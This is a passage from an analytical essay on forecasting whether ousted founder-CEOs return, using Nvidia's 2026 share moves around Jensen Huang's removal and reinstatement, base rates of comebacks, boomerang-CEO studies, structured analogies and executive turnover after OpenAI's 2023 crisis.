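Subtracting the S&P 500's change removes too little of that sell-off if Nvidia usually moves more than the market. If it normally moves twice as far, a 9.3% fall in the index would have brought Nvidia down 18.6% with Huang still in charge. Only 9 of the 27.7 points would then need another explanation, and the accounting reports could explain most of those.

Measuring from 12 November causes the opposite error. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026), the shares lost 12.75% over the five sessions to 13 November while the main indexes rose. About a third of that loss came on the day of the announcement. The rest came on the other four days, three of them before the announcement, when investors may already have been selling because they feared that Huang would leave.

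### When the company moves the index

Nvidia is so large that changes in its share price move the S&P 500. The Associated Press' *Drop for Nvidia's stock weighs on US market after Huang's resignation* (2026) reported during the 12 November session that Nvidia's fall was pulling the US market down.

Part of this problem is simple arithmetic, because Nvidia is in the index. Suppose that it made up 5% of the S&P 500 before Huang's return. Its 31.1% rise then added about 1.6 points to the index, and the other companies rose by

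(4.73 − 0.05 × 31.05) / 0.95 ≈ 3.3%

Nvidia's abnormal return was about 28 points when measured against the other companies, rather than 26. But those companies also rose because of Huang. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends on Nvidia's chips, gained 22%. If the news caused the whole rally, nothing should be subtracted from Nvidia's gain, and the effect was the full 31 points.

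Comparing Nvidia only with other chip companies makes the estimates worse, because the same news moves their shares too. On 23 November an index of chip stocks rose 14%, which would cut the estimate to 17 points, but much of that rise was a response to the news about Nvidia. On 12 November the rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom gained 5.9% and 5.5% because investors expected them to benefit from Nvidia's trouble. Measured against those two, Nvidia's fall that day was 10 points instead of 4. A better comparison would use companies that have little to do with AI but usually respond to interest rates and the economy as Nvidia does, though few such companies exist.

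### What investors believed about Huang

The two announcement days are hard to reconcile if both measured Huang's value and nothing else. In dollars, the abnormal fall on 12 November was about $7 a share and the abnormal rise on 23 November about $33. After allowing for the 19% chance that traders already gave him, the rise puts Huang's value at

$33 / 0.81 ≈ $41 a share

If Huang was also worth $41 a share on 12 November, a $7 fall means the announcement cut the chance of his running Nvidia by only 17 percentage points (7 / 41). But three days earlier traders had thought him likely to keep the job, and early prices afterwards implied a 10.8% chance that he would return by the end of December. Those figures suggest that the chance fell by at least 39 points, which would have lowered the share price by about $16.

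Some of the gap probably comes from selling before the announcement. Besides learning who would run the company, investors learned on 23 November that the administration supported Huang, that he reportedly faced no criminal charges, and that a leadership fight that had unsettled the whole AI industry was over. They may also have come to value Huang more during the sell-off, since Nvidia invests in many of the companies whose finances worried them.

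Hong's headline valuing Huang at $1 trillion is therefore an overstatement. Nvidia's market value rose from roughly $3 trillion to $4 trillion in a day, but it had been even higher before he resigned, and over the whole episode the shares fell about as much as the market. The safest conclusion is that investors strongly preferred Huang's return to the situation on 20 November. We don't know how they would have valued Nvidia under a respected permanent successor, because they never saw one.

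The share price can't show how Nvidia will perform either. The stock had lost some of its gain by the next day, according to Stanciuc. A better test will be to compare Nvidia's results with forecasts made while Huang was out. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported that on 17 November, under Kress, Nvidia told investors to expect fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. Revenue between about $126 billion and $134 billion would suggest that Huang's return made little difference to near-term sales. Higher revenue would be only weak evidence that his return helped, because customers will have placed many of the orders before he left.

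### Campaigns that failed or took longer

Three reinstatements in three years make a quick return look normal only if failed campaigns are left out. The table adds five cases from other companies in which the departed leader, employees or customers resisted the removal.

| Leader and company | Founder-CEO? | Back within a month? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Agreement after four days |
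| Matt Mullenweg, Automattic, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Confirmed in the job after three days |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Reinstated after eleven days |
| Dov Charney, American Apparel, 2014 | Yes | No | Suspended in June, dismissed in December |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Yes | No | Resigned in June; the board hired Dara Khosrowshahi in August |
| George Zimmer, Men's Wearhouse, 2013 | Founder, but no longer CEO | No | Never returned |
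| Arthur T. Demoulas, Market Basket, 2014 | No | No | Returned after about nine weeks |
| Arthur T. Demoulas, Market Basket, 2025 | No | No | On leave from May, dismissed in September |

Most of the unsuccessful campaigns lacked an advantage that Altman's or Huang's had. At Uber, more than 1,000 employees asked for Kalanick back, but they were only about a tenth of the staff, and no rival employer had offered to hire them all. Large investors had demanded his resignation, and months of scandal had given outsiders reasons to accept it. Uber had a committee of managers instead of an interim chief executive, so the lack of a successor isn't enough to bring a founder back.

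Charney tried to regain control of American Apparel, a clothing maker, by building a stake of about 43% with money from an investment firm. The deal gave the firm a say over his votes, and he did not get his job back. Zimmer had handed the chief executive's job at Men's Wearhouse, a clothing chain, to Doug Ewert two years before the board dismissed Zimmer as executive chairman. Customers complained, but the company had a permanent leader, and the directors soon published a detailed account of their quarrel with Zimmer.

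Even severe damage to a company can take weeks to make its owners give in, as it did at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain. In June 2014, relatives who controlled most of the shares removed Demoulas, a grandson of the founder. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, customers stayed away and shelves emptied. The owners could bear the losses for a while, and the dispute ended only when Demoulas agreed to buy them out for more than $1.5 billion. In 2025 his three sisters, who together owned about 60%, opposed him. The board put him on leave, partly over claims that he was planning another stoppage, and this time most employees kept working.

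Three of the five founder-CEOs (60%) returned within a month. Across all eight cases, the rate is 38%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95% for founder-CEOs and about 9% to 76% for all cases.

Missing failures are a bigger problem than chance. A founder who returns in days makes headlines around the world, while a petition that gets nowhere may rate a paragraph in a local paper. Suppose that the list includes every quick return of a founder-CEO but only a share, s, of the failed attempts. The corrected rate is

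3 / (3 + 2/s)

If the list includes one in four failures, the rate is 3 / 11, or 27%. If it includes one in ten, the rate is 3 / 23, or 13%.

A 15% to 25% chance of reinstatement within days seems a reasonable starting estimate for a founder-CEO who has a public campaign behind him and only an interim successor in the job. This range is a judgement rather than a measured base rate, and a careful search of news archives could change it substantially. Most ousted founders have no such campaign, so their chances are much lower. The estimate should rise well above 25% if most of the staff threaten in writing to quit and another employer is ready to hire them, or if a head of government is working on the founder's behalf. It should fall close to zero if owners with a majority of the votes oppose the founder.

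The count also mixes different kinds of campaign. Altman's supporters organized in public, Mullenweg may simply have had the votes, and Zimmer's admirers did little more than complain. Two of the three successes came within eleven weeks of each other in 2026. Boards may have become quicker to give way, perhaps because directors and founders remember how the OpenAI dispute ended, or the timing may be a coincidence.

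### Why the record of boomerang CEOs doesn't apply

The weak share returns under boomerang CEOs are a poor guide to what follows a rapid reinstatement. Boomerang CEOs in Insightia's data had been away for more than two years on average, while Huang missed seven trading days. That was too short a time for his knowledge of the business to go out of date or for Kress to introduce a strategy that he would have to undo.

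A rapidly reinstated founder also comes back for a different reason, because the removal caused or worsened a crisis rather than because a successor did badly. The business may have been doing very well. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year. Bingham and colleagues' ten-point gap partly reflects long-standing trouble that a company in this position doesn't have.

Investors also react differently to the two events. On average they respond badly when a company brings back a boomerang CEO, whereas Nvidia's shares rose by nearly a third. Boomerang CEOs also tend not to last long, but Altman was still running OpenAI three years after his return.

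A better starting point for revenue and profit is the company's own forecast from before the removal, compared with those of similar companies whose founders stayed. The forecaster should then adjust for what the episode changed. The complaint that led to the removal may still be unresolved, and Nvidia's directors could still receive damaging findings from their own investigation. But the directors' position is weaker than before because they publicly reversed a unanimous decision within two weeks. Jeremy Roberts of the advisory firm Info-Tech told Hong that the case shows even independent boards can't rein in founders. One case can't establish that, but directors who have had to reverse a removal will probably need stronger grounds to attempt another.

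## Whether the famous cases are good guides

After Huang returned, news outlets in several countries published lists of chief executives who had come back before him. *From Steve Jobs To Sam Altman* (Shrivastav, 2026) names four, *Nvidia, Disney, Apple* (24matins, 2026) names five and *Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) names nine. *黃仁勳11天、奧特曼4天！路透盤點7大CEO回鍋傳奇 賈伯斯也在列* (曾, 2026) relays a Reuters list of six to Chinese readers. CFi.CN also names six, and Phillips named five about a week earlier, when Huang's return was only a rumour. Together the six lists name 13 different people.

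| Returning chief executive | Lists, out of six | Shares after the return, against the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs, Apple | 6 | Ahead |
| Bob Iger, Disney | 5 | Behind |
| Larry Page, Google | 4 | Ahead |
| Howard Schultz, Starbucks | 4 | Ahead |
| Jack Dorsey, Twitter | 4 | Behind |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 3 | No listed shares |
| Michael Dell, Dell | 2 | Behind, until he took the company private |
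| Charles Schwab, Charles Schwab | 2 | Ahead |
| A. G. Lafley, Procter & Gamble | 1 | Behind |
| Kevin Plank, Under Armour | 1 | Behind so far |
| Matt Mullenweg, Automattic | 1 | No listed shares |
| Sean Rad, Tinder | 1 | No listed shares of its own |
| Sergio Ermotti, UBS | 1 | Not scored, since a US index is a poor yardstick for a Swiss bank |

Of the nine names with a score, four (44%) beat the index. Those four account for 16 of the 29 mentions of scored names (55%), so readers who go by how often they see each name will get a more favorable impression. The share of winners also varies widely by list, from two in five on the Reuters list to four in five on Phillips's.

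Bingham and colleagues, in MIT Sloan Management Review, published an average gap in returns rather than a share of successes, so comparing the two takes an assumption. Suppose that the index returns 12% a year and that a company's return relative to the index has a volatility of 30% a year. If the company trails by g a year on average, its chance of being ahead after three years is

Φ(√3 × (ln((1.12 − g) / 1.12) − 0.3² / 2) / 0.3)

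where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. An ordinary company, with g at zero, has about a 40% chance. (It is below half because a few big winners pull up the average.) A five-point gap lowers the chance to 30%, and the full ten-point gap lowers it to 21%.

The newspapers' 44% is higher than the systematic record suggests, but not surprisingly so. If the true rate were 30%, nine cases would still include four or more winners about 27% of the time. The newspapers' omissions are a clearer sign of bias. Bingham and colleagues describe five returning CEOs who did well and seven who did badly. The newspapers' lists include three of the successes (Jobs, Schultz and Schwab) a total of 12 times, but only two of the failures (Dell and Lafley) a total of three times. None of the lists includes Kenneth Lay, whose second stint at Enron ended in the energy company's collapse.

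Phillips measures gains up to November 2026, and so credits Page, like Jobs, with gains made after he stepped down. $10,000 in Google shares grew to $188,570 after Page's return, against $58,898 in an S&P 500 fund, but Page gave up his last job as chief executive in 2019. The market's early reaction is no better a guide. Google fell 2.4% on the news of Page's return and Disney rose 6.3% on the news of Iger's, so Nvidia's 31% rise shouldn't change a forecast of Huang's next few years much.

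### Seven founders who took charge again

Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 after losing a power struggle with John Sculley, whom he had recruited from Pepsi. He took charge of Apple in September 1997, in a financial year when it lost about $1 billion. Over the next three years its shares rose 414%, while the S&P 500 rose about 55%.

Michael Dell stepped down as chief executive of his computer company in 2004 but stayed on as chairman. The board asked him to return less than three years later, according to Connecticut Public's *With his sudden return to OpenAI* (2023). By then the company had lost its lead in PC sales to HP, and regulators were examining its accounts. Its shares fell about 40% between his return and 2013, when he and an investment firm took it private, while the S&P 500 rose by more than a fifth. The company has since returned to the stock market and become a major supplier of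 AI servers, so the judgment that his return failed applies only to about the first six years.

Bingham and colleagues call Jerry Yang's time as chief executive of Yahoo his second stint, although he had never formally held the title before. Yang co-founded the web company, but other people had run it since its first year, while he was a director and a prominent figure inside it. He became chief executive in June 2007, when Google was pulling ahead in search advertising, and the next year he turned down a takeover offer from Microsoft worth about $45 billion. Yahoo's shares had lost more than half their value by the time Carol Bartz succeeded him in January 2009, during a crash in which the S&P 500 fell about 43%.

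Twitter's board removed Jack Dorsey, a co-founder and its first chief executive, in 2008. He then founded the payments company Square and returned to Twitter in 2015, when its growth had stalled. Between his return and his departure in 2021, Twitter's shares rose by roughly 30%, while the S&P 500 more than doubled.

Charles Schwab shared the top job at his brokerage with David Pottruck until 2003, when he gave up his half but remained chairman. The board dismissed Pottruck in July 2004, when profits were weak, and Schwab took over. The shares rose 141% in three years, against about 40% for the index. Phillips writes that someone else had run each of the five companies on that list for at least two years, but Schwab had been away from the job for only about 14 months.

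Ron Shaich stepped down as chief executive of the bakery-café chain Panera Bread in 2010 but stayed on as chairman. He returned as co-chief executive within two years and became sole chief executive in 2013. Growth was slow, but the company was in no danger. Its shares roughly doubled between 2012 and its takeover in 2017, while the S&P 500 rose by about three-quarters.

Steve Ells, the founder of the restaurant chain Chipotle, became its sole chief executive in December 2016, after a series of food safety scandals. He had shared the job with a co-chief executive since 2009, so he was not returning after an absence. Less than a year later, he said he would step down. By then the shares had fallen about a quarter, while the index had risen 16%.

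Of these cases, only Dorsey's resembles the situation of a board that has forced out its founder-CEO. The board removed him, he later took the job back from a permanent successor, and the shares then lagged the market badly under him. Dell, Schwab and Shaich gave up the job willingly and went on chairing the board. Yang and Ells were already inside the company, and Jobs had never been chief executive before his return.

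### Two removals that lasted

Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's CEO in June 2017 after large investors in the ride-hailing company demanded it. That summer, the technology news site Recode reported that he was telling people he was "Steve Jobs-ing it", a reference to Jobs's return to Apple after being forced out. Dara Khosrowshahi took over within weeks and stayed for more than eight years, which is longer than average. *The Jensen Huang problem* (Wahba, 2026) notes that successors to founder-CEOs are more likely than their peers to leave early. Kalanick left Uber's board in 2019. The company made its first annual operating profit in 2023, and at the end of that year its shares were about 37% above their 2019 IPO price. The S&P 500 had risen by about two-thirds over the same period.

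Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, lost his job as CEO in September 2019. Investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion that January, but its planned IPO fell apart after outsiders saw its losses and the extent of his control. Neumann held a majority of the votes and could have fought his removal, but he agreed to leave and give up much of his voting power because the company needed money that investors wouldn't provide with him in charge. WeWork went public in 2021, lost nearly all its value and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. Neumann offered more than $500 million for it the next year, but the company chose other investors.

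The WeWork and Uber cases are much better evidence about whether founders return than about whether they should. Much of WeWork's trouble came from long leases it had signed while Neumann was running it, so its collapse doesn't show that removing him was a mistake. Uber's recovery doesn't prove that removing Kalanick was right, either.

### How close a case has to be to Jobs

Jobs is on every list of famous cases. Ponasso (2026), in *De Steve Jobs a Sam Altman*, Guyot (2026), in *Jensen Huang de retour chez NVIDIA*, and Shrivastav all place him at one end of a range and Altman at the other. The pairing is odd because Altman was out for less than a week, while Jobs was out for about 12 years.

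Steve Jobs isn't a boomerang CEO by the definitions used for the other cases, though almost every article on the subject begins with him. In 1985 he was Apple's chairman and ran its Macintosh division, while John Sculley was chief executive. The directors sided with Sculley and took away Jobs's operating duties, and Jobs resigned a few months later. He had never been Apple's chief executive before he left, so he had no record in that job to compare with his successors'.

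Steve Jobs returned to Apple because the company needed an operating system. By 1996 it had failed to build a modern one and was looking for one to buy. It negotiated with Be, a company founded by another former Apple executive, before settling on NeXT, the computer company Jobs had started after leaving Apple. Apple paid about $400 million for NeXT, and Jobs joined as an adviser. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Gil Amelio, in July 1997 and made Jobs interim chief executive that September. NeXT's software became the basis of the Mac's operating system and later the iPhone's. If Be had asked for less money, Apple might well have bought it instead, and Jobs would not have returned, at least not then.

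The success also took a long time to show. The iPod arrived in 2001 and the iPhone in 2007. At the end of 2000, more than three years after Jobs returned, Apple's shares were up about 35%, slightly less than the S&P 500. The 414% gain over three years depends on measuring to September 2000, just before a profit warning halved the share price in a day. Forecasters usually have to judge a returning founder after three years, and at that point they could have rated Jobs excellent or ordinary depending on the month.

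Apple's history is of much use in forecasting a current case only if that case shares several of the following features. The company is close to failure after several chief executives have tried to fix it, but it still has loyal customers and a strong brand. The founder has spent years running something else and brings back a product or a team that the company badly needs. The board lets the founder drop most of the existing plans. A large new market is also within reach, which is outside any founder's control.

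Almost none of this applies to Huang. Nvidia was reporting record revenue, and 曾 points out that Huang's return differs from those in which a struggling business called its founder back. The risks to his second tenure are also different. *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) lists congressional investigations, lawsuits and the law firm's inquiry that his own board commissioned. On 18 November, Combs (2026) reported the biographer's view in *Jensen Huang won't make Steve Jobs-style comeback, Apple chief's biographer says*. That view holds up well as a judgement that the two men's situations differed, but the forecast that Huang would not be back was proved wrong five days later.

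Of the people in OpenAI's 2023 dispute, Ilya Sutskever, rather than Altman, most resembles Jobs in 1985. Like Jobs, he was a co-founder who had never been chief executive, lost a boardroom fight, and then started a company in the same field, Safe Superintelligence. For the rest of the analogy to hold, OpenAI would have to falter, buy that company and put Sutskever in charge some time in the 2030s. Few people would consider that likely, and forecasters in 1985 should have given Jobs's return roughly the same odds.

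### Structured analogies

Forecasters can still use individual cases. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a method that makes it harder to pick whichever case supports a hunch. Experts list as many similar past situations as they can, rate how similar each is to the current one, and note which outcome each implies. Someone else then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case rated most similar. A forecaster working alone can get some of the same protection by settling the ratings before looking up how the cases ended.

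Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid, by asking experts to choose among a few possible decisions. Experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, still less than half. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but they may have known more to begin with.

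Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, found a more modest benefit from structured analogies, which improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement, while group discussion among experts improved it by 54%. Both studies are about events other than leadership changes. They fit the earlier evidence from Lovallo and colleagues that several analogies do better than one favourite, and together they support using structured analogies as one input among others.

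As a worked example, a forecaster on the evening of Monday 20 November 2023 might want to predict whether Altman, who has been removed, will be chief executive again within a month, and within a year. By that evening, most employees have threatened to leave, Microsoft has offered them jobs, and an interim chief executive is in place. The ratings below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Past case | Similarity | Reason for the rating | Back within a month? | Back within a year? |
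|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demoulas, Market Basket, 2014 | 6 | Staff revolt crippled the business; but he wasn't the founder, and the majority owners opposed him | No | Yes |
| Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | 5 | Founder-CEO without a permanent successor; but few staff asked for him, and big investors wanted him out | No | No |
| Charney, American Apparel, 2014 | 4 | Founder-CEO with an interim successor; no mass threat to resign | No | No |
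| Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | 3 | Founder-CEO; but the company was short of cash and its main investor wanted a change | No | No |
| Dorsey, Twitter, 2008 | 2 | Founder-CEO; but a co-founder took over for good straight away | No | No |
| Jobs, Apple, 1985 | 1 | Co-founder; but the chief executive stayed in place | No | No |

Using the outcome of the top-rated case as the forecast would have correctly predicted Altman's return, but it would have put that return more than a month away, when in fact he had a deal the next day. Anyone rating these cases now also knows how the OpenAI dispute ended, which probably leads them to rate Market Basket higher.

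Weighting every case by its rating is more cautious than following the top one. The ratings add up to 21, so the weighted chance of a return within a year is 6 / 21, or 29%. For a return within a month it is zero, which nobody should conclude from six cases. A common fix is to add one imaginary case of each outcome, ignoring the ratings:

(0 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 12.5%

The forecaster then has to consider how OpenAI differed from the six companies. None of them had another employer ready to hire the whole staff, and none depended so completely on people who could leave within days. A supermarket can win back its customers when it reopens, but an AI lab loses most of its value if its researchers have moved to Microsoft. To raise the probability of Altman's return from 12.5% to 50%, these facts would have to be seven times as likely if he was about to return as if he wasn't. Most evidence is not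 that strong, but a letter that nine in ten employees eventually signed may be.

The next removal of a founder-CEO at an AI lab will have the opposite problem. In 2023, the rule drawn from past cases was that a removed founder would not return within a month. Most people will now give Altman's case the most weight and expect a return within days, based on that one addition. The 15% to 25% starting estimate for founder-CEOs with a public campaign is a useful check on that overcorrection.

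The ratings should also give far more weight to whether employees can leave together, whether a successor has signed and who holds the votes than to the stated reason for the removal, because each of these affects how hard it is for the board to stand by its decision. *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* (Tian, 2026) gives nearly the same reason for Huang's removal as OpenAI's directors gave for Altman's, but founders who left over quite different complaints have also stayed out or come back.

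### What each case is evidence for

A famous success shows that an outcome is possible and says little about how likely it is. Suppose that 2% of returning chief executives do as well as Jobs did. Among 167 of them, the number that Bingham and colleagues studied, the chance of at least one such success is

1 − 0.98^167 ≈ 97%

If the true rate were 10%, the chance of at least one case like Jobs's would be almost exactly 100%. Such a case is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it should barely change a forecast. A forecaster has to count the other cases to tell the two rates apart.

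Jobs's return is mainly a reason not to put the chance of a spectacular comeback at zero. Schwab and Shaich are more useful, but only for forecasting the return of a founder who left willingly, stayed on as chairman and was away for a year or two. Their cases suggest that such a return can go well when the business is basically sound. Dell started from the same position and did badly for shareholders over the following six years, so this small group has two good outcomes and one bad one. Ells and Yang are evidence that a founder who already knows the company from the inside may still be unable to fix it in a crisis. Neither of their cases is much help to a board that has just forced its founder out.

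Dorsey's case is the best single guide to what happens when an ousted founder-CEO returns after years, but it is only one case. Kalanick's case shows that an ousted founder can stay out even when he has a large stake and no permanent successor is in place. Neumann's shows that even a majority of the votes may not save a founder if his company needs outside money. Both cases should lower the estimated chance that a founder keeps or regains his job once his investors have turned against him, even if his admirers compare him to Jobs.

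Altman's return to OpenAI is evidence that employees can reverse a removal within days if they can credibly threaten to leave together. Kolev, who helped measure the averages for boomerang CEOs, didn't treat him as a typical case. In an NPR story carried by Connecticut Public, Kolev said that nothing significant had changed at OpenAI in such a short time, and that Altman's return might calm the company because employees supported him so strongly. Bingham was less sure, and expected the chaos inside OpenAI to have a lasting impact.

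## Who leaves after a founder is removed or reinstated

The departures that followed Altman's return seem to support Bingham's prediction of a lasting impact. Within about ten months, three of OpenAI's other co-founders and its chief technology officer had announced they were leaving. But people often leave successful technology companies, so a forecaster has to estimate how many would have left anyway.

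If a founder's removal lasts, it should lead mainly his allies to leave, often within weeks. If he is reinstated, the company should keep his allies but lose people who backed his removal. Many more employees leave because the company's prospects or their own pay have changed, whoever is in charge, and those departures can come at any time.

### Executives who follow the chief executive out

No study appears to have measured how many people leave after a board forces out a founder-CEO. The closest evidence on senior managers covers CEOs in general. *Co-Worker Complementarity and the Stability of Top Management Teams* (Hayes, Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) followed the four best-paid managers below the CEO at US listed companies from 1994 to 2000. It counted managers as having left if the company no longer listed them as executive officers a year later.

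| Years covered | Managers who left within a year | Expected exits from a team of four |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 13.8% | 0.55 |
| Years when the CEO changed | 17.7% | 0.71 |
| Years when the CEO changed and the new one had been at the company for less than five years | 24.4% | 0.98 |

Changing the chief executive adds about 4 percentage points to normal turnover, or about 11 if the successor is a relative newcomer. Even the larger increase amounts to less than one extra departure for every two companies.

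Hayes and colleagues argue that managers are worth more to a company when they work well with its CEO. When the CEO goes, that extra value disappears, and an outside job or retirement becomes more attractive. Their data fit this explanation, since managers who had been at the company for about as long as the departing CEO were the most likely to leave too. If this is the main reason managers leave, a founder who returns within days should cause few extra exits among those who worked well with him.

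These figures mix retirements with dismissals. Fee and Hadlock's *Management turnover across the corporate hierarchy* (2004) examined dismissals separately, using data on the top five executives at 443 large companies from 1993 to 1998. Other executives were more likely to leave around the time a CEO was dismissed. According to Michigan State University's *MSU professors find CEOs and non-CEO execs get fired* (2005), the risk was greatest when the new CEO came from outside, and the executives who found new jobs usually ended up with lower pay or at smaller companies. Hadlock concluded that senior managers have a strong incentive to help keep their CEO in office. Executives who campaign for a founder's return may therefore be protecting their own jobs as well as showing loyalty.

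Most of these exits come quickly. *Does a CEO turnover lead to a CFO turnover?* (Talukdar, Mollah and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a spike in departures within six months of a new chief executive's arrival. In its own data on US listed companies from 2005 to 2019, chief financial officers were more likely to leave in the year after a CEO did. Forced CEO exits had a stronger effect than voluntary ones on forced CFO exits, while voluntary CEO exits had a stronger effect on voluntary CFO exits. Only 3.3% of the companies changed CFO in an average year, which is so low that the records probably miss many departures, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

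Some of the excess turnover is a selection effect. Xu found that high executive turnover in years when the CEO changed occurred mostly at companies that were performing poorly, and that a change of CEO did not raise turnover at companies that were doing well. Managers at a failing company have reasons to leave, and the board has reasons to dismiss them, even if the CEO stays. OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026 were growing fast, so the 11-point excess is probably too high an estimate for companies like them.

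Pay also affects when executives leave. CHRO Association's *Retention grants for C-suite after CEO departure* describes research on CEO departures from 2010 to 2016. After these departures, almost 40% of companies gave some top executives extra pay to stay. Executives who received a grant most often left in the third year, when a typical grant had fully vested, while those who received nothing most often left within the first year. Boards presumably gave grants to the people they most wanted to keep, so the grants may not explain the whole difference. Still, a forecaster who checks after 12 months may mistake a delayed departure for a decision to stay.

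A reasonable starting forecast is that 15% to 20% of senior managers will leave within a year of a founder's ouster at a healthy company. If the board hires an outsider or the company is in trouble, 25% is a better forecast.

### Other employees and inventors

The research on ordinary employees is specific to founders, but it covers deaths rather than ousters. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* found that more employees leave after a founder dies. The increase in turnover was larger at older and bigger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. This suggests that staff can still care about the founder after a company has grown larger and older. An ouster may affect turnover differently, because employees can follow the founder to a new company or take sides in a boardroom fight.

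Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni (2020) studied departures of local leaders at 287 sites of a US hospitality company, with an average of about 22 months of data per site. When a high-performing leader left, resignations jumped and then kept rising, so a count taken in the first month would have missed much of the effect. Hotel and restaurant workers change jobs far more often than AI researchers, so only the pattern, not the size of the increase, is likely to apply to AI researchers.

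Employees may leave even when the founder merely becomes harder to reach. Grimpe, Murmann and colleagues, in *Retaining Employees When Startups Professionalize*, followed 13,737 employees of 1,797 German start-ups until 2017. Once founders handed some decisions to managers, the rate at which other employees left was 4.5 times as high. If 10% would normally leave in a year, that implies

1 − (1 − 0.10)^4.5 ≈ 38%

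The effect was stronger for younger employees, who had more to learn from the founders, and weaker where there were more founders. It was about as large among people who moved to better-paid jobs, so dismissals don't seem to explain it. But start-ups appoint managers when much else is changing, and the founders in this study stayed at their companies. A factor of 4.5 is too large to apply to a founder's removal without better evidence.

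Baron, Hannan and Burton, in *Labor pains*, found that turnover also rose, especially among the most senior employees, when leaders of young technology companies changed their approach to employment, and that the departures then hurt performance. A successor who keeps the founder's way of working should therefore lose fewer people than one who replaces it.

For inventors, the closest measured event to a founder's removal is a takeover. In *Acquisitions as catalysts for inventor departures in the biotechnology industry*, Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2025) matched inventors at acquired biotechnology companies with similar inventors elsewhere and found that a takeover made inventors 20% more likely to leave. If 10 in 100 would otherwise have left, 12 would leave after a takeover. A takeover changes the owners, the budget and often the research programme, so an ouster that changes none of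 these might have a smaller effect.

### What early employees are worth

Some people are much harder to replace than others, which a count of departures doesn't capture. Choi and colleagues, who studied deaths at young US companies, also measured the effect of losing early joiners, the non-founders who joined in a company's first year. The death of one early joiner reduced both employment and revenue by about 6% over the next five years, compared with similar companies, and the damage was still present after ten years.

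Losing someone hired in the second year had only a small, temporary effect, which peaked within two years and was no longer statistically significant by the fifth. Choi and colleagues attribute the lasting damage to the loss of organizational capital, which early joiners help founders build and take with them when they go. Grief fits the results less well, because it should fade with time and wouldn't explain why companies lost more when the person who died had previously earned more.

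Early joiners also became more valuable as companies aged. At companies between 6 and 11 years old, losing one reduced employment and revenue by about 10%. The losses were roughly twice as large in industries that sell mainly to other businesses as in those that sell to consumers. They were also larger in industries that employ more graduates, though no larger in high-tech industries than elsewhere.

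The 6% figure doesn't apply to a large AI lab. Most of the companies were small, so one person was a large share of the staff. Surprisingly, these companies didn't make up the loss by hiring. Someone who resigns can also train a successor, which limits the damage, or join a competitor, which adds to it.

The definition of an early joiner fits OpenAI poorly too. The company started in 2015, and Mira Murati and Brad Lightcap both joined in 2018, so the study would class them as later hires. But Lightcap set up the first versions of OpenAI's finance, legal and human resources teams, according to *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026). At a company that spent years on research before it sold a major product, the functions a departing executive built may be a better guide to what the company loses than the year they joined.

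### OpenAI's leaders after November 2023

The table lists the best-known leaders of November 2023 who later left, with the reasons they gave.

| Leader | Role in November 2023 | Departure | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Directors | November 2023 | Agreement for Altman's return | Neither had worked for OpenAI |
| Andrej Karpathy | Co-founder, researcher | February 2024 | Personal projects | Founded Eureka Labs, an education company |
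| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist, director | Board in November 2023, company in May 2024 | A project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, researcher | August 2024 | Hands-on research into making AI act as people intend | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September 2024 | Time for her own exploration | Founded Thinking Machines Lab |
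| Bob McGrew | Research executive | September 2024 | To take a break | None announced at the time |
| Barret Zoph | Research leader | Late 2024, and again in June 2026 | New opportunities, the first time | Thinking Machines Lab, then OpenAI again in early 2026 |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | August 2026 | To start something new | A venture he had not yet named |

Of the six people who were directors when the crisis began, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were on the board a year later. Both were still directors at the two-year anniversary. Larry Summers, who had joined as part of the settlement, resigned that month after his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein was published. His resignation was unrelated to the dispute over Altman.

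Six co-founders were working at OpenAI when the board removed Altman, and three of them had left by August 2024. Greg Brockman took a sabbatical that month, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported alongside the departures in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*. He was back by November, so it would have been a mistake to count him as a loss.

Most of the leaders in the table who left did so in the first year. Nobody else left in the second year, and Lightcap was the only new departure in the third. This timing is consistent with the crisis having contributed to the exits, but we can't calculate an attrition rate from a list of well-known departures because it leaves out colleagues who stayed. Several safety researchers also left in 2024, some after disputes over how OpenAI was treating their work.

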